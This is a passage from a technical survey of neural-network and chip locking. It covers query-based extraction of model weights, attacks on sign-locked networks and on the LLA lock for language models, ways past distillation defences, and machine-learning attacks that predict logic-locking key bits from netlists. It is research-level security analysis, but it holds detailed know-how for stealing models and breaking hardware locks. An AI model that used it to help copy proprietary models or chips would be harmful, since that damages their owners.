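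Li found the same with AlexNet, an older image classifier. Random wrong 256-bit keys lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 91.0%. Li attributes this to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off so that the network learns to work without some of them. The share of locked neurons probably matters too. A 128-bit key locks 40% of the MLP's 320 hidden neurons, while a 256-bit key locks fewer than one in 2,700 of AlexNet's neurons.

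The loss of accuracy also depends on which layers contain the key bits. In LeNet, 64 key bits in the convolutional layers reduced accuracy by only 4.7%, compared with 49.1% in the fully connected layers. An owner can reduce accuracy further by protecting more neurons, but wherever the three-query test works, the attacker needs only three more queries for each extra neuron.

### Extracting weights that nobody published

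In HPNN's threat model, the attacker starts with the weights. An attacker without them must also recover them from queries, which critical points make possible. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) compared this problem to breaking a cipher with chosen inputs.

Suppose the attacker has found that the example network's output changes formula at (1, 2), where y is 2. The attacker takes equal steps forwards and backwards from this point, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the starting point. The linear parts cancel, leaving only the effect of the neuron that switches.

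| Step | y after stepping forwards | y after stepping backwards | Sum minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in x₁ | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 in x₂ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 in both | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The first two rows show that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. If they had the same sign, the step in both inputs would have given 0.5, so their signs differ. The attacker now knows that P's weights are proportional to either 3 and −2 or −3 and 2. The correct pair depends on which side of the border is active, which is exactly what HPNN's key bit hides. Publishing a sign-locked model therefore gives the attacker the rest without any queries.

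Unlocking a network can take far fewer queries than extracting one. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries to extract an MNIST network with 100,480 parameters, although their copy's outputs were within 2⁻²⁵ of the original's. Li and colleagues unlocked an MLP with 218,058 parameters using 444 queries.

The 2020 attack recovered the signs by trying combinations, so the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of neurons. It was also designed for an attacker who knew the architecture, could send any input, and saw raw outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to recover signs in 2024, but others then showed that attempts to recover the weights themselves failed beyond the third layer. Potluri and Koushanfar wrote the same year that such attacks were usually limited to two or three layers.

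In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) overcame that limit. They found that critical points from deeper layers contaminated the calculations, and that some of the linear equations lacked enough information to fix the weights. After correcting for both, they extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. Attacking the layers of the MNIST network separately took about 209 million queries and two hours. The extracted copies were accurate on 73% of the input space, partly because some weights matter only in regions where the attacker cannot observe them.

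Another of their experiments is directly relevant to sign locks. They gave the attacker the weights, up to sign, of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Someone attacking an HPNN model with every neuron locked would be in almost the same position. The 2024 method got 15 signs wrong, while theirs recovered all 1,792 signs in layers two to eight. Near a chosen input, they measured how the output responded to small steps in many directions and solved for the contribution of each neuron in the layer. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, which reveals its sign. Because they solved equations instead of trying combinations, adding key bits to a layer would not by itself make the work grow exponentially.

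Designers can no longer rely on keeping the architecture secret either. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, inferred it from the recovered weights of small convolutional networks. Each filter covers only a patch of the image, so most of a recovered weight vector is zero, and the size of the nonzero patch gives the filter size. The distance between patches gives the filter's step across the image. The method identified every layer correctly, and extracting one of the networks took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes.

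### Locks of other kinds

Li and colleagues claim that their attack extends to every lock of this type that they can foresee. They argue, without testing it, that the attack would work on locks that replace the sign flip with a different arithmetic operation, locks in which a key bit changes a single weight, and locks with key bits in convolutional or pooling layers.

The argument works when few key bits affect each neuron. If one bit changes one weight, the neuron has two possible borders, and the attacker can query the device near each to see which is real. If a key bit doubles the pre-activation value, the neuron's own border does not move, but the doubling passes through the ReLU and moves borders in the next layer, where the attacker can test for it. With a convolutional filter, the attacker can run the same test at many positions.

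Goldstein's scheme of swapped filters and rows is harder to attack because several swaps can affect the same neurons. An attacker would have to test groups of key bits together. But all the layers share one key, so bits recovered from an early layer would also unlock later ones.

The extension that Li and colleagues propose does not apply to locks that derive a key for every weight from one master key. In NN-Lock, a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs uses all 176 bytes of the expanded key, so it has up to 2^128 possible borders. The published weights don't show where any of these borders is, and the attacker cannot begin by finding a critical point on the copy.

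Weight extraction might. Anyone who learns a true weight w can rearrange NN-Lock's decryption formula to get the key byte k from w and the stored weight w′:

k = S⁻¹[w′] ⊕ w

The first 16 weights would reveal the master key and therefore the entire network. Extraction normally leaves a neuron's overall scale unknown, but NN-Lock's one-byte weights allow few possible scales. Deep-Lock's decimal weights would be harder to recover exactly.

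The method would still have to work on real hardware, which often uses low-precision numbers. Li assumed 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and left 16-bit and 8-bit formats for later, noting that they could make both the key test and the layer check less reliable. If a chip rounds its results to whole numbers, a small step may not change the output.

The activation function also matters. Li and colleagues replaced the transformer's usual activation function with ReLU. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that any activation function that is not piecewise linear would stop their attack, but researchers have since adapted weight extraction to some other activation functions.

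### Devices that return only a label

Many products output only the winning class. The three-query test then almost always fails, because a tiny step from a random critical point leaves the label unchanged. Ordinary test images don't help much either when wrong keys hardly affect accuracy, as with ResNet-18.

The attacker has to work on the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal and a tiny step can change the label. The boundary is flat within a linear region and bends where a neuron switches. The attacker finds the boundary by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them, then follows it to a bend. The boundary's directions before and after the bend contain information about the weights of the neuron that switches there.

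*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind that could in theory produce an equivalent network, but the computation it needed to find signs grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then presented a faster method, whose computation grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size.

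Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed that estimate in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. They found neurons in trained networks that were active for practically every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. They instead work out such a neuron's effect from the borders of the next layer. These neurons would do little to protect a sign lock, because reversing the sign of a neuron that is always active makes it always inactive, which changes the network's behaviour everywhere.

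In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo extracted trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, they report that the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The attack took about 5 billion queries with four layers and about 106 billion with six, and used nearly all of them to find bends in the decision boundary. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to sort those bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster, which reduces computing time but not the number of queries needed to find the bends.

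Their method for recovering signs gives the best available evidence on a sign-locked device that returns only labels. A neuron's weights affect the direction of the decision boundary on the neuron's active side but not on its inactive side. They compare the two directions with the known weights at many bends in the boundary and take the side that matches more strongly as the active one.

The test used an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the attacker started with the weights up to sign and 50 bends per neuron. The method recovered 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, compared with 337 for the older method. A further consistency check corrected the other four.

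That test supplied the bends without measurement error. In the full extractions, each bend took about 265,000 queries. At that rate, finding 50 bends for each of 510 neurons would take about 6.8 billion queries, whereas Li and colleagues needed 444 for a 128-bit key when they could see the scores. An attacker with a locked model's published weights could probably use fewer than 6.8 billion, because they could use the weights to decide where to look for first-layer borders. A device that processes a million queries a second would take about two hours to process 6.8 billion. At 64 milliseconds per image, the best speed of the unlocked FPGA network described earlier, the same number would take almost 14 years.

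## Defences designed against query attacks and model copying

After recovering every HPNN key in their tests, Li and colleagues designed a replacement, LLA (December 2025), which protects large language models. It addresses two weaknesses of sign flips: wrong keys had hardly affected the larger networks, and an attacker could test many of the key bits one at a time.

### Choosing the neurons to lock

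LLA works on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with a feed-forward module that processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The module multiplies the token's numbers, X, by a matrix U that expands them into a longer list. It then applies an activation function σ to each number in the list and multiplies the result by a matrix D, which returns it to the original length:

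Y = σ(XU)D

Large language models can lose many of their parameters and still perform well. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Llama2-13B performed almost as well after a quarter of its layers were removed. But the models depend heavily on a few unusually large values, known as outliers. In another study they cite, suppressing six outliers harmed a 7-billion-parameter model more than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

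LLA therefore locks the neurons that produce outliers. The owner runs random inputs through the model and finds the first block whose feed-forward module has outputs more than five times the average size. The owner then scores each neuron in that module by multiplying its average activation by the sum of the absolute weights connecting it to the outlier outputs. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 4 and weights of 2 and −3 to two outliers scores 4 × (2 + 3) = 20. The owner locks the highest-scoring neurons and doesn't have to retrain the model.

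### Mixing and shuffling

The secret key shuffles the locked neurons' values. Shuffling alone would be weak, because an attacker could mute each neuron in turn to find the few that matter most, then try every ordering of those few. LLA prevents this by first mixing the values with a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another.

Suppose four locked neurons have the values 2, 10, 0 and 0. The Hadamard matrix for four values has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. Multiplying the four values by this matrix gives 6, −4, 6 and −4, so the outlier, 10, is no longer visible. Multiplying by the matrix again restores the original values.

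If a wrong key swaps the first two mixed values, the second multiplication gives 2, 0, 0 and −10. The outlier has moved to a different neuron and changed sign. The 2 is unchanged because the matrix's first row is all 1s, so the order of the values doesn't affect their sum. LLA also multiplies the matrix by random signs, which can turn such a row into a mix of 1s and −1s.

The full construction uses three matrices. P moves the chosen neurons to the front of the list, R mixes them, and K shuffles them according to the key. Each is orthogonal, which means that multiplying it by its transpose (marked ᵀ) cancels it out. The locked module computes

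Y = σ(XUP) R K (KᵀRᵀPᵀD)

Since σ acts on each number separately, P can reorder the numbers before or after σ with the same result. The middle of the formula then becomes PRKKᵀRᵀPᵀ, which cancels and leaves σ(XU)D. The owner publishes the products UP and KᵀRᵀPᵀD, and the chip supplies K. With a wrong key, K′, the product K′Kᵀ doesn't cancel and the values stay scrambled.

### Fifty-six switches and 44 bits

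The chip shuffles the values in groups of 16 with a Benes network, a set of small switches that each pass two values straight through or swap them. A network for 16 values has seven stages of eight switches, or 56 in total. Each switch takes one key bit, so the lock uses 56/16 = 3.5 key bits per neuron, as Li and colleagues report. For groups of four, the network has three stages of two switches, so the lock uses 6/4 = 1.5 key bits per neuron.

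Different keys can have the same effect. Sixteen values have 16! orderings, about 2.1 × 10^13, so specifying one takes only about 44 bits. (*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula, log₂ n!, to calculate how much malware someone could hide in the order of a model's weights.) The 56 switches have 2^56 settings, an average of about 3,400 for each ordering, and any setting that produces the correct ordering will unlock the group.

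| Locked neurons | Groups of 16 | Key bits | Bits needed to specify the orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 896 | 708 |
| 2,048 | 128 | 7,168 | 5,664 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 28,672 | 22,656 |

The nominal key length is thus about a quarter too high. This makes no practical difference to an attacker who has to guess the whole key, since 708 bits are still far too many to guess. Li and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 0.1% for 7,168 key bits.

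### Two hours on one graphics card

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four models from the Minitron family, two with about 4 billion parameters and two with about 8 billion. Random wrong keys made all four unusable at every key length. HPNN's sign flips reduced performance only slightly in most of the same tests.

They then attacked the lock with access to a working device that returned logits. Their best method replaced the unknown shuffle with a grid of adjustable numbers and trained them until the copy's outputs resembled the device's. The largest number in each column then gave the guess for the shuffle. A genetic algorithm did worse. Each run had two hours on one graphics card, and they report the best of three attempts.

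Success was measured by fidelity, the share of locked neurons that the attack returned to their original positions. Fidelity never exceeded 86% with 256 locked neurons or 38% with 8,192. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot recover the original model's functionality.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. A random ordering places one neuron per group correctly on average, or about 6%, so even the 38% shows that the attack was learning the key. Two hours on one card is also very little computation for a thief who wants a model that was very expensive to train. The 2024 attack on HPNN followed training with a search for wrong bits, but the LLA test had no second stage. An attacker who had recovered 86% of the positions could keep the most confident guesses and repeat the training on the others.

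The researchers also tested which parts of LLA matter. Without the mixing step, some wrong keys left a model working fairly well because they happened to keep most of the critical neurons in place. The shuffle is essential. When the researchers kept the mixing but replaced the shuffle with sign flips, the attack recovered every key bit of one 4-billion-parameter model under several settings.

### Attacks that nobody has tried on LLA

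Li and colleagues give two reasons why geometric attacks like their own should fail against LLA, but they tested neither. First, the locked layer has more neurons than inputs (9,216 neurons and 3,072 inputs in the smallest model), which usually defeats the three-query test. Second, mixing ties the key bits together, so the attacker can't test them separately.

A widening layer does not always prevent extraction. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted all the parameters of networks with such layers, including some networks with smooth activation functions. Their method exploits jumps that occur when numbers overflow in a particular kind of privacy-preserving arithmetic, so it would not apply directly to LLA.

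The algebra of LLA may allow another attack. Everything before the shuffle is public, so an attacker can calculate the 256 values that enter it. If the attacker also saw the module's output for a single token, they could solve linear equations for the 256 values that left the shuffle. Matching the two lists would give the ordering. An attacker who sees only the final logits can't do this, because many later blocks lie between the module and the logits. But a customer who owns the hardware might find the module's output in the traffic to external memory. LLA's threat model rules out reading the key but doesn't mention reading this output.

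An owner who starts from a public model faces a further risk, which researchers have studied in schemes that run the model with disguised weights on an ordinary graphics processor and correct the results in a protected part of the main processor. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several of these schemes share a flaw. Shuffling or rescaling the columns of a weight matrix doesn't change each column's direction, and fine-tuning barely changes it. A thief can therefore match the disguised columns to those of the public model. The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also removes an added mask before matching the columns.

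Neither group attacked LLA, but its mixing step would probably not prevent this. The threat model gives the attacker all the model's parameters, which should include R. The attacker could find P by matching UP to the public model, apply P and R to the public version of D, and compare the result with the locked matrix row by row. The best matches within each group of 16 would reveal the shuffle without any queries. This would not work against a model that its owner trained from scratch and never released unlocked.

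### Retraining the locked block

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might use distillation to replace the entire protected block without the key. They argue that holding a wrong key fixed and retraining around it can take more resources than training a new model, but they give no experiment to support this.

With 256 locked neurons in the smallest model, the key affects only 256 rows of the published matrix KᵀRᵀPᵀD, or 786,432 of about 4 billion weights. A thief could retrain only those rows to reproduce the device's answers.

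The position of the lock may make copying harder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, hid some layers of five language models, replaced them with random weights, and trained the replacements on the original model's answers to about 51,000 prompts. When they hid only the last layer of Llama2-70B, the copy scored 73% on reasoning tests, against the original's 74%, and kept 72% of the original's score on a trivia test. When they hid early layers instead, the copy's trivia score fell to almost zero. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*, reports that hiding a single early layer of Llama2-7B gave about as much protection as hiding all 32.

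LLA locks the first or second block, where these results suggest that distillation is hardest. However, the thief in Huang and colleagues' experiments started from random weights. A thief attacking LLA would have a much better starting point, because they have the block's real weights in scrambled form and know that each scrambled value belongs in one of 16 places. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well LLA would resist retraining.

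### Truncating the outputs

Grailoo and colleagues at Tallinn University of Technology concluded that locking weights is the wrong defence for neural-network chips. They locked one layer at a time in five small image classifiers and measured how accurate an attacker's copy became after being trained on the chip's outputs, a method called distillation. They found no selection of weights that could be locked with little overhead and still withstand distillation.

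One proposed defence makes the model's answers less useful for training a copy. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the proposed designs, each score has 16 bits, and the defence discards the least significant bits before softmax.

Suppose three classes score 6.4, 5.9 and 2.3. Softmax gives them probabilities of 62%, 37% and 1%. If the chip drops the decimals, the scores become 6, 5 and 2, and the probabilities change to 72%, 27% and 1%. The top class is the same, but an attacker who trains a copy on these probabilities learns the wrong relation between the classes. Truncation can also hide the top class when two scores are close. If the second score were 6.1, the first two classes would tie at 6.

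The five classifiers recognised handwritten digits, clothing, or house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset). Their original accuracy ranged from 81.4% to 97.4%. The thief could query the chip with the entire dataset.

| What the chip returns | Owner's accuracy | Thief's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from 5-bit scores | 1–7% lower | At least 15% lower, and at least 40% lower on the simpler SVHN network |
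| Probabilities truncated after softmax | A larger loss, since most become zero | Lower |
| Only the highest probability, or the highest three | Unchanged | Highest of all the defences |

If these losses are percentage points below the original, the thief's copy of the simpler SVHN network was at most about 41% accurate, while the owner's network was at least 74% accurate. Truncating the scores also slightly reduced the number of LUTs and the power the chip used. The thief's copies stopped getting more accurate after 5,000 to 10,000 queries for digits and fewer than 2,000 for house numbers.

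In the last row of the table, the thief received only the top class, which carries less information than truncated scores, yet the copy was more accurate. This suggests that a thief who receives distorted probabilities can get around the defence simply by keeping only the top class. The labels would contain a few extra errors, about as many as the owner suffers, but the copy would probably be nearly as good as in the top-class test. Grailoo and colleagues' thief trained on the distorted probabilities without this step.

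Defences for language models have a similar weakness. Antidistillation sampling, for example, changes a model's choice of words so that a copy trained on its answers learns badly. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training made the copy significantly more accurate and required no extra queries.

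Libon and colleagues argue that a distillation defence means little unless its designers specify how many queries the thief can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the interface allows. A company that runs its model in the cloud can limit all of these to some extent by capping queries, watching for suspicious accounts and no longer returning probabilities. A company that sells a chip has much less control, because the buyer can query it continuously.

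### Rounding against weight extraction

Coarser outputs also interfere with attacks that calculate a network's exact weights, since these attacks measure tiny changes in the output. MIT students Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this in a course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, by running the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on nine very small networks. The attack succeeded on eight with 64-bit outputs and on none with 32-bit outputs, although rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in 10 billion.

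They then changed the attack to take the largest steps possible without crossing a border between linear regions. Suppose a device rounds its output to the nearest 0.01 and the true slope is 3. A step of 0.001 changes the output by 0.003, which rounding usually hides. But the outputs one unit to either side of the starting point differ by 6.00, which gives the slope to within about 0.005.

| Output precision | Successful extractions with the new attack |
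|---|---|
| 20 bits or more | 6 of 6 |
| 18 bits | 5 of 6 |
| 16 bits | 1 of 6 |
| 14 bits or fewer | 0 of 6 |

These networks had only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and the students counted a copy as useful if its average error was below 50%. The results are fairly encouraging for a defender, despite their title. Rounding to 16 bits changed the outputs by about five parts in a million, which would hardly matter to a classifier, and many FPGA designs already use numbers that short. A thief could still use distillation or the slower attacks that need only labels.

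### Neurons trained to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to stop weight extraction by changing how the owner trains the network. Their method adds a penalty to the loss for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that similar neurons switch on and off together, so an attacker who steps across a border sees their combined effect and can't separate them. Because attacks recover a network layer by layer, Kurian and Aysu consider protecting the first layer enough. The defence requires no changes to the chip.

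The tests used networks with 784 inputs and two to eight hidden layers. The existing attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to about four hours but did not extract any protected version within 48 hours. The protection changed accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point and sometimes improved it.

Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security. They saw the attack fail at the step that sorts measurements by neuron, and expected it to need a longer search. In NC State University's announcement (2025), Kurian said, "We know this mechanism works," while Aysu expected that attackers would eventually get around it.

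About a year later, in November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that similar neurons rarely switch together at the scale the attack uses. At each of three small step sizes, they made about 1.6 million probes around borders in six protected networks, and no probe crossed the borders of two first-layer neurons. The attack software was sorting good measurements badly.

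The software has to decide which measurements come from the same neuron, and each measurement gives the weights only up to an unknown scale. The old rule accepted a match if about ten of the 784 weights agreed after rescaling, even if the others disagreed. Similar neurons often passed this test, and a single false match merged two groups.

Wu and colleagues instead find the one scale that best fits all the weights and check that the bias fits it too. For example, doubling the measurement (3, −2, 5) matches two of the three weights in (6, −4, 9), which might satisfy the old rule. But no single scale fits all three, so the new rule treats the two measurements as different neurons.

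With this change, the attack recovered the weights of every first-layer neuron in all six networks, up from none. The largest relative error was about two parts in 10 million. The experiments covered only the first layer and left out the signs, but that is the layer Kurian and Aysu recommend protecting.

A stronger penalty would not necessarily help, because the defence also fails when two neurons are identical. Suppose both have weights 3 and −2, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 1 and 4. An attacker who steps across their shared border measures 5 × 3 and 5 × (−2), which still gives the correct ratio of 3 to −2. The attacker can replace the pair with a single neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by 5, and the copy will behave exactly like the original.

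## Predicting key bits from a netlist without a working chip

A dishonest foundry has the netlist of a locked chip months before anyone can buy a working one. Until then, it has no working chip to query and has to infer the key from the netlist alone. Since 2018, researchers have trained machine-learning models to guess each key bit from the gates around it. Random guessing gets about half the bits right, so they use 50% accuracy as the baseline for every attack.

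### Traces of the key

In the simplest locks, the type of a key gate reveals its bit (0 for XOR and 1 for XNOR). Designers therefore run synthesis again after locking to hide this link. An XNOR gate is equivalent to an XOR gate followed by an inverter, and the synthesis tool can merge that inverter into a neighbouring gate.

Suppose the designer of the toy circuit (a AND b) OR c locks the wire after the AND gate with a key bit of 1. The tool can merge the extra inverter with the AND gate to make a NAND gate. The netlist then has a NAND gate, an XOR key gate and an OR gate in a row. A circuit originally designed with a NAND gate there and locked with a key bit of 0 would have the same three gates. The attacker can't be sure which circuit the designer started with, but one case may be more common than the other. If 80 out of 100 such groups have a key bit of 1, an attacker who always guesses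 1 will be right 80% of the time.

Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes*, tested what allowed their attack to predict key bits. They inserted XOR and XNOR gates without regard to the key bit, which broke the circuits but removed any link between gate and bit. The attack's accuracy fell to 50%, so the leak came from the choice of gate, not from the randomly chosen locations.

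### Relocking a circuit to make training data

An attacker who knows the locking method can make as many training examples as needed by locking circuits with their own keys. SAIL, a 2018 attack, uses such examples to train two models, which *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* calls the change prediction model and the reconstruction model. The first predicts whether synthesis has altered the gates around a key gate. If it has, the second predicts what they looked like before. The attacker then reads the key bit from the restored key gate, 0 for XOR and 1 for XNOR.

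SnapShot, the 2020 attack by Sisejkovic and colleagues, predicts the key bit directly, without the reconstruction step. The attacker makes 1,000 copies of the locked netlist, adds 64 new key gates with known bits to each copy, and synthesizes them all. This gives 64,000 labelled examples from the same circuit that contains the unknown key.

For each key gate, SnapShot records the surrounding gates as a list of 400 numbers, with gates nearer the circuit's inputs on the left and gates nearer its outputs on the right. Each gate type has its own number and empty positions are 0, so the toy circuit's NAND, XOR and OR gates become a 3, a 5 and a 4 among zeros. The attack arranges the list in a 20 by 20 grid, like a small image, and a convolutional network predicts from it whether the key bit is 0 or 1. The researchers chose the network's layers with a genetic algorithm, which took about a day on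 one graphics card.

SnapShot predicted 82.60% of the key bits correctly on seven circuits with 64-bit keys, compared with 72.11% for SAIL. These circuits came from ISCAS-85, a standard set of circuits with a few hundred to a few thousand gates each. On six larger circuits, the biggest with almost 99,000 gates, SnapShot's accuracy was 80–81%.

SnapShot was much more accurate when it was trained on relocked copies of the target itself. When trained on other circuits, it averaged only 61.56% accuracy across seven modules of a RISC-V processor, and on one module it was barely better than guessing. The foundry already has the target netlist, so it can normally train on relocked copies.

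### Gates as a graph

A graph neural network works directly on a circuit's gates and wires. This describes the circuit more naturally than a list of 400 numbers, because a gate can feed any number of others. Each gate starts with a few numbers that describe it, and in each round the network combines them with the numbers of its neighbors, the gates connected to it. After three rounds, a gate's numbers reflect everything within three wires of it.

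OMLA applies a graph neural network to the gates around each key gate. The network receives each gate's type, its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs, and its distance from the key gate (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022, *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security*). It then classifies the whole group as 0 or 1, which is the predicted key bit.

*OMLA* reports a best accuracy of 97.22%. *DeepAttack* (Raj, Das and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 93.39% for a later attack, 3.84 percentage points higher than OMLA, which implies that OMLA averaged about 89.6%.

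### Fixing a key bit to 0 and to 1

Some locks use multiplexers as key gates. Each multiplexer receives the original wire and a decoy, and the key bit selects one. An attacker can't predict the key bit from the gate type, which is always the same, but can use a carelessly chosen decoy to help predict it.

Suppose the designer of the toy circuit puts a multiplexer after the AND gate and uses c as the decoy. The circuit computes (a AND b) OR c with the right key bit, but c OR c with the wrong one. Since c OR c equals c, a synthesis tool would delete both the AND gate and the OR gate. Designers rarely include gates that do nothing, so a key bit that lets the tool delete gates is probably wrong.

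SWEEP and SCOPE automate this comparison, called constant propagation. They fix one key bit to 0, run synthesis, and record features such as area and power, then do the same with the bit fixed to 1. SWEEP trains on circuits with known keys to learn which differences indicate the right value, while SCOPE needs no training. If the two versions are too similar, either attack can leave the bit undecided. The method is less suited to XOR key gates, where fixing the bit leaves either a plain wire or an inverter.

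*Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* (Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues, 2021) presents a multiplexer lock called D-MUX, designed to stop attackers from predicting key bits from the netlist. In one arrangement, a pair of multiplexers can swap two wires. Both wires stay connected even under the wrong key, so synthesis has no unused logic to delete.

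Sisejkovic and colleagues also proposed a test for any lock. One party locks random circuits, and another guesses the keys and learns after each round which bits were right. The circuits contain either only AND gates or a random mix of gates. A lock fails if the guesses become better than chance on either kind of circuit. They stress that passing does not prove a lock secure.

### Predicting the missing wire

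*MuxLink* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) justified that caution within the year. It first confirmed that SWEEP and SCOPE got only about 50% of key bits right on D-MUX and a similar lock. It then broke both locks by predicting which of each multiplexer's two input wires belonged in the circuit.

MuxLink removes the multiplexers, which leaves some gates without an input. It trains a graph neural network on up to 100,000 pairs of gates from the same netlist, half of them joined by a wire. The network scores each possible missing connection from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't have to relock the circuit, because its unlocked part provides the training examples.

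Suppose two multiplexers swap two wires. The possible connections score 1 and 0.8 at the first gate and 0.9 and 0.4 at the second. MuxLink chooses based on the second gate, where the gap between the scores is larger, and that choice also determines the connection at the first gate.

MuxLink recovered an average of 96.87% of the key bits across 64 locked circuits with keys of 64 to 512 bits. It did better on larger circuits, where the lock changed a smaller share of the wiring. On the ISCAS-85 circuits, the recovered designs differed from the originals in 3.39% of output bits.

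The attack works because real chips reuse the same pieces of circuit many times. The random circuits in the D-MUX designers' test probably contain much less repetition, so a lock could pass that test and still be easy to break in a real chip.

### From correct bits to a correct key

*LIPSTICK* (2024) notes that success in these attacks is reported as the share of key bits predicted correctly. If each bit has probability p of being right and the errors are independent, an n-bit key has n(1 − p) wrong bits on average, and the whole key is right with probability pⁿ. The table applies these formulas to a 128-bit key.

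| Accuracy per bit | Example | Wrong bits, on average | Chance that the whole key is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Guessing | 64 | 1 in 3 × 10^38 |
| 61.56% | SnapShot, trained on other circuits | 49 | 1 in 9 × 10^26 |
| 72.11% | SAIL | 36 | 1 in 1.5 × 10^18 |
| 82.60% | SnapShot, trained on the target | 22 | 1 in 42 billion |
| 90% | – | 13 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 96.87% | MuxLink | 4 | 1 in 59 |

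Errors on different key bits are probably not independent. MuxLink recovered some keys completely and made several mistakes on others, so it probably recovers complete keys more often than its average accuracy would imply if errors were independent.

An attacker can also search near the predicted key, but this helps much more if the attack identifies which bits are doubtful. About 2 × 10^17 keys differ from a given 128-bit key in exactly 13 places. If the attacker instead knows which 20 bits are doubtful and is certain of the other 108, only about a million candidates remain. MuxLink can identify doubtful bits. At its strictest setting, it predicted only about 30% of the bits but got all of those right.

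### Locks designed to resist learning

Designers have tried several ways to keep machine-learning models from finding patterns that reveal key bits. *UNSAIL* adds key gates whose surroundings look identical but whose bits differ. *ALMOST* (Chowdhury, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) searches for synthesis settings that leave less for an attacker to learn. Truly random logic locking (TRLL) sometimes replaces an inverter in the original circuit with an XOR key gate, so the correct bit for an XOR gate can be either 0 or 1.

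OMLA gets about 50% of TRLL's key bits right, which is no better than guessing. In *INSIGHT*, Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik (2024) report that their own first attempt did no better. To find out why, they used software that shows which gates influence a network's predictions, and they found identical groups of gates with opposite key bits. For example, one group might have an XOR key gate with a bit of 1 and another an XNOR key gate with a bit of 0, but both act as inverters when the key is right.

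They therefore trained the network to predict whether the original circuit had an inverter or a plain wire at that point. This prediction and the type of key gate together determine the key bit. An inverter means 1 for an XOR gate and 0 for an XNOR gate. Before synthesis, this raised accuracy on TRLL from about 50% to 99.5%. Synthesis made the attack harder, but accuracy stayed well above chance on all four locks in the table. The table gives averages for 128-bit and 256-bit keys.

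| Lock | OMLA | INSIGHT, before synthesis | INSIGHT, after synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRLL | About 50% | 99.6% | 79.6% |
| TRLL+, a later version | About 50% | 96.5% | 75.1% |
| TroMUX, multiplexer key gates | About 50% | 88.3% | 83.1% |
| RGLock, modified XOR and XNOR gates | About 50% | 79.5% | 74.8% |

INSIGHT also recovered 77.4% of ALMOST's key bits, 78.6% of UNSAIL's and 99.5% of those in a multiplexer lock called SimLL.

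The most worrying result for industry involves TestMAX, a commercial Synopsys design tool that offers both versions of TRLL. Mankali and colleagues used it to lock three processors and a 193,141-gate GPS circuit with 128-bit keys. INSIGHT predicted 127 of the 128 bits correctly in six of the eight tests. An attacker with any way to check a key could fix the wrong bit in at most 128 tries.

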